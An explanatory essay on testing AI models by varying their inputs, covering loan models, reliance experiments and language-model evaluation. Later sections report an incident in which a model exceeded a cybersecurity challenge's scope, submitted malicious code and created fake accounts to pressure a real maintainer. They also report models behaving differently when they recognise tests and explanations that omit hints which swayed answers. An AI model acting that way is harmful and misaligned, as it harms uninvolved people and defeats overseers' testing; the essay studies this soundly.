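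Economists responded to Lucas by trying to build models from things they expected policy not to change, such as people's preferences. The equivalent for an AI model is to ask which of the patterns it uses would still hold if people behaved differently.

Nadia's lender could cause such a change with its own website. Its form asks for monthly debt payments, and applicants who try different entries will learn that lower payments help. Ignoring interest, someone who owes £9,000 pays £375 a month over two years but only £150 over five. If many applicants stretch out their loans before applying, low payments will be a weaker sign that people owe little. The lender's record won't show this until people start to default. A loan officer could see the danger earlier, and ask for the total owed, if she knew that the model responds to monthly payments and that people can lower them without reducing their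 debts.

### Rare cases and missing answers

A large record may contain very little evidence about an unusual applicant. If a model's chance of making a mistake is p in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of being right n times in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the lender's model has been right in 1,000 checked cases, including 10 applicants who had recently arrived from abroad. If it made mistakes 0.3% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right. But even if it made mistakes on 26% of new arrivals, it would have about the same chance of getting those 10 right. The record is therefore strong evidence that the model is accurate for applicants in general, but weak evidence that it is accurate for new arrivals.

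Input tests can help here, because a tester can invent as many realistic new arrivals as she likes. She might find that the model treats having no credit history in the country like a history of missed payments. That would give her good reason to doubt its refusals of new arrivals, despite its perfect record. If the model instead relied on new arrivals' income and debts, as it does for everyone else, and she had reason to believe that these affect their repayment in much the same way, the larger record would be more relevant to them.

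Sometimes the ground truth comes late. The lender won't have the full results of a five-year loan for five years, and may have replaced the model by then. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out how often such applicants repay by approving a random sample of those the model would refuse, though some of these loans would go bad. A hospital couldn't test its model in the same way, by sending home patients the model predicts are likely to die.

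Input tests give results the same day, so they can provide a reason to stop using a model before the missing outcomes arrive, though they can't replace those outcomes. Computational reliabilism allows this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as a reason to use a model's outputs, but one that other evidence can defeat. It includes stress-testing among the practices that support a claim of reliability. A test that revealed a pattern like the asthma rule would provide evidence against using the outputs.

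## Does probing lead people to rely on the right outputs?

People who know a model's weaknesses don't always act on that knowledge. A loan officer may know that a model misjudges new arrivals, yet still follow its refusal of one because she is busy or the refusal looks sensible. Only experiments can show whether understanding a model leads people to accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. As with the experiments on prediction, few of these let people change the inputs, so the evidence about tests like Nadia's is mostly indirect.

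### Following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. They warn that people's ratings of their own trust don't necessarily show whether they over-rely or under-rely on a system.

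Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's decisions, of which 80 are right. She then spends an afternoon changing inputs to see how the model behaves, and reviews another 100 decisions, of which 80 are again right.

| | Before her tests | After her tests |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating of her trust in the model (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Right outputs she follows (out of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects (out of 20) | 14 | 6 |
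| Her correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 78 |

After the tests, she trusts the model more and follows more of its right outputs, but she now misses most of its mistakes. She used to do slightly better than the model alone, and now she does slightly worse.

Trust ratings are poor predictors even of how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations.

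The accuracy of people's decisions can mislead too. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, F the share of right outputs that people follow, and R the share of wrong outputs that they reject. When there are only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions is

$$aF+(1-a)R$$

If people follow right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount d, F rises by d and R falls by d, so their accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d. With a model that is right 75% of the time, following it ten percentage points more often makes people five points more accurate, even though they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Experimenters therefore need to report F and R separately.

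Someone may also agree with a model by coincidence. If the loan officer would have declined an applicant anyway, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on the model. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. Researchers can then count how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their decision when they were right and the AI was wrong.

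### Seeing a model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured prediction, reliance and error detection separately. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model used two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some people and eight for others. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the model's prediction. The two-input and eight-input models made the same prediction for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

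In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary flats, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. On average, people would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

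The researchers also included flats for which the model's predictions were much too high. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overvalued because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The later experiments investigated why.

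| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no with it |

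The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simplest visible model and the eight-input model with hidden weights, including when the researchers labelled the hidden model a human expert.

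Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the weights missed the mistake. The extra numbers may have distracted them from the odd layout. Also, those who could predict the model's output well had just written down a price that was too high, which may have pulled their own estimate upwards. The fourth experiment supports the distraction explanation, because nobody in it had to guess the model's prediction, yet the effect remained until a warning drew attention to the layout.

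More basically, someone can predict a model's output without noticing that it is wrong. A person needed only the model's rule to predict the inflated price, but to reject it they also had to ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a flat with one bedroom. Nadia's method depends on this comparison with background knowledge, and many participants evidently didn't make it even with the number in front of them. The researchers did, and they used what they had noticed about how much bathrooms raised the model's prices to design flats that it would overprice. Knowing how a model responds can therefore help someone who is looking for its mistakes, as Nadia would be if she chose tests that might expose them. But none of the participants could change an input, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary users would find such a mistake for themselves.

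### Explanations as persuasion

Professionals can also accept a reassuring display without questioning it. For the 2020 paper *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with software that graphed the effect of each input. The researchers had planted several problems. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned this. Another noticed the spike in the graph and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems.

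Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw graphs with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Overall, about two thirds considered the model ready. People who had more experience of machine learning, and those who read the graphs more accurately, tended to be more cautious. The survey didn't measure whether anyone would have accepted particular wrong outputs.

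*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured this in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would be about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

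On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, this kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who learned to rely on it less.

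They also found a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. The AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people were 51% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 75% accurate with the AI, which was 87% accurate by itself. Anything that persuades people to follow such an accurate model ten percentage points more often will make them about seven points more accurate, even if it teaches them nothing about when the model is wrong.

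Later research has mostly supported this doubt. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites one meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions but explanations added no further benefit, and another analysis, of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, though only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation that points a loan officer to a figure on a payslip could do this, but one that merely says "income was important" probably wouldn't.

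In their own experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave an overall verdict on each car, which was right for 75% of them. Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone. Others saw explanations, and a third group saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts.

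| What people saw besides the overall verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Most of the improvement in the last column came from people following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Even the best group did worse than someone who always followed it.

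The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI only when the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved much as they did without the separate verdicts. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the two agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement might well be a good sign, so relying on it wasn't foolish. But the result suggests that Nadia might take agreement between the model and her beliefs as proof and pay little attention to a conflict, which is often the stronger evidence.

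### When people can interact with the system

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) comes closer to Nadia's situation. In one experiment, people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Some could change a defendant's age, previous arrests and other details, and see how the AI's prediction changed. Others saw a fixed display with colours showing which way each detail had pushed the prediction. Half of the test cases were defendants under 25, whom the researchers had left out of the training data, and the AI was about ten points less accurate on them.

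People found the interactive version more useful, but it did little to improve their decisions and may have reinforced their biases. This is a reason for caution about what-if tools, but the interactive display also included the model's numerical weights, which the fixed display left out. The weights could have caused any difference between the groups, and work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that such numbers can do harm.

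More recent studies of interaction often measure trust instead. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people reviewed loan applications with advice from two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. People who could ask what-if questions rated their trust at 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.98 for people who received no explanation. But the study had only 15 participants, divided among four kinds of explanation. In a group of four, a two-point increase in one person's rating would raise the average by half a point.

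The larger problem is that Sunny doesn't report how often people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Everyone used a good model and a bad one, so a useful explanation should have widened the gap between their trust in the two. Higher average trust doesn't show that it did. Sunny even reports that people were more accepting of the bad model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

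*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested what-if explanations that give one specific alternative, such as the income that would have led to an approval. The experiment did not confirm earlier findings that these explanations improve understanding and trust.

People's impressions of a system's accuracy can also change when the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked 107 people to review a system that marked faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time throughout. Some people only said whether each output was right, while others also corrected the mistakes by hand. The researchers told half the participants that the system would learn from their feedback, although it never did.

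People who corrected mistakes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Believing that it was learning made no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment neither trust nor estimates of accuracy differed significantly between the groups. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Its accuracy was again constant, but people thought it was improving, whether or not they gave feedback. All three experiments were about correcting outputs rather than changing inputs, and none measured reliance. They do show why a user's sense that a system is getting better or worse shouldn't replace a count of its mistakes.

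### Separating control, effort and information

People who test a model might make better decisions for at least three reasons. Choosing their own tests may help them, the work may make them think harder, or the results may give them information that other people lack. Designers need to know which reason applies, because only the first is a reason to let people choose their own tests.

Making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them decide first, can help even if it gives them no new information about the model. Raees and Papangelis list this method, called cognitive forcing, among those that have improved reliance. The participants in the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also had to decide first, which may be why seeing the weights did them no harm. If an experiment compares a what-if tool with the output alone, any benefit could therefore come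 merely from the tool slowing people down.

Some designs separate these influences. Honeycutt and colleagues independently varied whether people corrected the system's mistakes and whether they believed corrections would change the system. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares two ways of explaining why the AI's answer is better than an alternative. In one, the person enters the alternative, and in the other, the system predicts which alternative the person would have chosen. When the prediction is right, people in both conditions get much the same information, but only those in the first have had to commit to an answer.

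A trial of input tests could go further by letting one person in each group choose the tests and giving the others the same tests and results.

| Group | Chooses the tests | Enters the changes | Sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typists | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watchers | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison group | No | No | No, but sees as many ordinary outputs |

Comparing testers with typists would show the effect of choosing the changes, and comparing typists with watchers would show the effect of entering them. Comparing watchers with the last group would show how much the information helps. Choosing a test also takes thought, so the researchers could ask half of each of the first three groups to write down a prediction before each result. If watchers who did this caught as many mistakes as testers, control would probably matter less than effort.

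The tool should be simple. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) suggests limiting people to one edit at a time so that they can see which input caused the output to change. The Feature Space Navigator, described in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), would suit the testers because users choose the changes themselves instead of having an explanation program choose them.

Afterwards, everyone would judge the same new cases, first alone and then with the model's output. Some wrong outputs should come from a fault that the tests can reveal, such as ignoring an applicant's savings, and others from a fault that the tests would probably miss, such as a cutoff that is slightly too high. People who had learned about the first fault would reject more of the outputs it caused and still follow the right ones. If the tests had only made people suspicious, they would reject more outputs, both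 right and wrong. If the tests had only reassured them, they would accept more of both, like the people who saw two verdicts agree about a car.

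## Does the method work on language models and agents?

The lender's form has five boxes, so Nadia can list everything she might change. A language model takes in free text, and people use it for many different tasks. Changing the input can still show what affects the output, but it is harder to change only one thing, and a single test proves less. The method is harder still to apply to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running code and sending messages.

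### When the input is text

Suppose Nadia describes her finances to a chatbot and asks whether to apply for the loan. It advises her to wait, but when she changes "I earn £30,000" to "I earn £36,000", it advises her to apply. Like changing a box on the form, that edit changes almost nothing except her income, but most edits to a message have side effects. If she replaces "I lost my job last year" with "I was sacked last year", she changes both the tone and the likely reason for the job loss. If she deletes the sentence, her message becomes shorter, and the model may respond as if she has worked without a break.

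She also can never be sure she has varied everything relevant, because the order of her sentences, her spelling or her politeness might affect the advice. She can still test a single suspicion well by wording it in several ways. To find out whether losing her job matters, she could write five messages that mention it in different words, five that say she kept her job, and five that mention the colour of her car. If the advice depends on the job in every wording and never on the car, the job is probably what matters. If mentioning the car changes the advice just as often, she has mostly learned that the model is sensitive to wording.

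A chatbot also receives inputs that aren't in her message. Developers usually give it instructions that users can't see, and many chatbots store facts from earlier conversations. If the chatbot stores something from her first test, her second test will differ from the first by more than the change she made. She can avoid this by turning the memory off and starting a new conversation for each test. But she can't remove the developer's instructions, so her results may not hold for the same model in another company's product.

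Agents take in even more that their users don't see. Sanchez and colleagues point out that agents increasingly act across people's files, applications and the web. Whatever an agent finds there becomes an input, as do the results of its own earlier steps, so an agent given the same instructions twice can soon be working from different information each time.

### Chance and wording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Under Woodward's definition, a cause only has to change the probabilities of the outputs, but detecting such a change takes many runs.

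Imagine a developer who wants to know whether an AI travel agent adds insurance that customers didn't request. It does so in 18 of 30 runs. When the prompt also mentions that the customer is on a tight budget, it does so in 12 of 30. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs with each prompt, a 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

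| Insurance added without the fact | Insurance added with the fact | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 20 points | −5 to 45 points |
| 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 20 points | 10 to 30 points |

The first result is consistent with both a large effect and no effect. The second is good evidence that mentioning the budget makes the agent add insurance less often, but it covers only those two prompts. The developer would learn more about budgets in general from ten pairs of prompts with 20 runs each than from one pair with 200.

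A few runs can also miss a serious problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the challenge and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Someone who watched three of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing none of the nine.

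Chance also complicates tests that compare pairs of prompts. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, pairs of clinical cases differing only in the patient's gender or race. GPT-4 gave different diagnoses or treatment suggestions in 37% of the pairs. To interpret this figure, we need to know how often GPT-4 changed its answer when given the same case twice. If it did so 20% of the time, chance could account for more than half of the differences. Some differences might also be medically appropriate, because certain diseases are more common in some groups. But GPT-4 overestimated how common sarcoidosis was in Black patients and hepatitis B in Asian patients, which a doctor could recognise as a mistake.

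The form of a question can matter as much as the facts in it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models' definitions were correct 94% of the time, but after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time to produce an example of it that met given conditions. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly classified those lines as not rhyming. Today's best models are well ahead of all seven, so their failure rates may be lower.

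### From one answer to the next

When Nadia tested incomes of £30,000 and £40,000, she knew that £35,000 lay between them. Prompts have no such order, so people have to judge for themselves which questions are similar, and they tend to judge as they would for a person. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this works for people. Humans misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f\* be the correct understanding and f any understanding that a person might have. A good exam is a set of questions S for which

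$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it can pass an exam written for people without understanding the concept correctly.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people make such inferences, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A program trained on their responses predicted that people would be more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

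The researchers then used this program to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. Let y be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's estimate of the probability that it will. The score for one question is

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger α gives more weight to predicting the model's mistakes, which matters most to someone who will use a model only when very confident in it. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are the results for GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much smaller model.

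| Confidence needed before using the model | Alpaca | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight when people needed only 50% confidence, and the worst when they needed 99%. The differences in the last row are small, and that row uses the program's estimates of people's beliefs. But Vafa and colleagues also give an example of how a better model can lead to more mistakes. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, so people use it only for arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. People who see it solve the harder problems will probably give it the easier ones too, and get wrong answers.

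A likely reason for such mistakes is that people expect AI to do worse on the things they find hard themselves. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT answered 82% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and that its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Yet the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for humans.

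Experience didn't always correct this. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of people settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

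People can also lose confidence for poor reasons. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw stranger but equally useless answers. Of those who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

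*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's usefulness depends on whether people can find out where it is reliable, as well as on its average accuracy. If Nadia wants a chatbot to calculate her loan repayments, she should test it on repayments she can check, because a clear explanation of compound interest is weak evidence that it will calculate the repayments correctly.

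### Asking a model to explain itself

Nadia could only infer why the loan model declined her, but she can ask a chatbot to explain its advice. To check the explanation, she can change something in the prompt that might affect the advice, then see whether the advice changes and whether the explanation mentions what she changed.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's explanations mention what influenced its answers. They ask a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat it with a hint that a particular wrong answer is correct. Suppose the hint favors B, and the model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 60 of 100 with it. The hint seems to account for about 40 of those 60 answers, since the model would probably have chosen B in the other 20 anyway. If only 10 of the model's explanations mention the hint, the model has acknowledged it in at most about a quarter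 of the cases where it changed the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how hints affect models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. An explanation that leaves out such a hint is missing a cause of the answer, though the omission doesn't prove that the model is hiding something.

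Models' predictions of their own success are unreliable too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several of the most advanced models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. An agent's report that a task is going well is therefore a poor substitute for checking the work.

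### Replaying a real incident

The most detailed recent comparison of what models say with what they do comes from the AISI incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, but the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the challenge. No real-world harm resulted.

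*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The test made use of the summary that software substitutes for the record of an agent's work when that record becomes too long for the model to process. This summary becomes the input for the next step. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. Someone who read only the task instructions would have missed this misleading input.

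The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in every replay. They then made up to 16 extra edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was using the real internet. Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no extra edits to 16. A separate program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

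With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The same edits changed the model's answers, so it had taken in the new information. The edits could still have had a small effect on its actions, since a model that attacked 89% of the time would attack in all 25 runs about one time in 20. All the replays also began from a summary of work that had already led towards the attack, so they don't show whether the same facts would have prevented the model from forming the plan.

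A direct instruction made far more difference. When the researchers made the 16 edits and also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This drop was large enough to detect with 25 runs, unlike the 20-point difference with the travel agent. The replays suggest that Mythos 5's behaviour in this situation depended much more on an explicit prohibition than on facts that would lead most people to stop.

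Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in five of the six other models they compared, but the gap depended on how they worded the question. Six of the seven models often attacked after the same edits that led them to answer that an attack would harm a real person. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real. The word "harm" may have prompted some models to answer cautiously, so a user who tries only one wording could misjudge how well a model's statements predict its behaviour.

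The models' reasons were often poor as well. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 mentioned in 90% of its responses that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no better evidence than testimony from a witness who would accuse John whether or not he was guilty. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In the runs with all 16 edits, the model also reached this conclusion more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support it.

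They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it complete its task. If so, the plan to attack partly led the model to claim that the maintainer was simulated, rather than the other way around. Removing the file from the summary would test whether it contributed to that conclusion. If the model still called the maintainer simulated, the file was either irrelevant or only one of several sufficient reasons, like the postcode of the applicant whose income and savings could also have earned her an approval.

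### When a model recognises a test

People test an agent to learn how it will behave in use, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can mislead testers. A model may take harmful actions it would avoid in real life because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also behave unusually well if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

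They found signs of both in a second experiment, which placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated target | Stated that the results of its actions were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
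| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, nearly always recognised that the results were fake, so its 32% may not apply to real networks. It was still breaking the rules of its task, though. Anthropic's newer models had low figures, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better behaviour outside tests.

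Test runs provide less evidence about real use when the agent recognises them as tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent never attacks in 300 test runs. If the tests are like real use, an agent that attacks 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of this result. But suppose the agent recognised 240 of the runs as tests, and it never attacks when it recognises a test. Only the other 60 runs are then informative, and an agent that attacks in 5% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests would have about the same chance of never attacking in those 60. The number of informative runs may be even lower, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

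Recognition can also spoil a comparison between two prompts. Telling an agent that its target is a real, uninvolved person may make the prompt look more like a test of its conduct. If the agent then stops, the cause could be that fact or a suspicion of being watched. The second would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays.

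Conversely, a model can mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, a document on the model's testing and safety, which reports simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Mythos 5 also mistook a real maintainer for part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

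It also helps to know why a model behaved well. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but when they held back, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A tester could remove the obstacles and rerun the challenges. If the stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 would then attack and Opus 5.5 still wouldn't.

### After an update

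Even an accurate picture of a model can become outdated when the developer changes the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

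Suppose there are 1,000 patients. The old version of the model makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients, and the doctor catches them because she checks those predictions herself. The new version makes 20 mistakes, all about elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks. The model makes fewer mistakes overall, but the number that affect patients rises from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 930 out of 950, or 98%. An update can score this well and still do harm if its few new mistakes are in the cases where people have learned to rely on the model.

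They also tested the effect in a game. Players could accept an AI's recommendation or work out the right answer themselves. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, while working out the answer earned nothing. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players then earned more, unless the update introduced new mistakes. In that case they earned less than with the old AI, because they had to learn again when to trust it. These players could discover the change because they saw the result of every decision. A lender that waits years to see whether borrowers repay would take much longer to discover it.

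Updates to language models can change their behaviour substantially, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. In AISI's simulated challenges, attempts to deliver malicious code almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The opposite happened with OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 never made such an attempt in hundreds of runs, but its successors did.

Users can protect themselves by saving their test prompts, the results and the number of runs, then repeating the tests after every update. The doctor's saved tests should include plenty of elderly patients, even though the old version was always right about them, because she has stopped checking the predictions for them. A developer can also change the hidden instructions without changing the model's name, so it makes sense to repeat a few tests occasionally even when nobody has announced an update.
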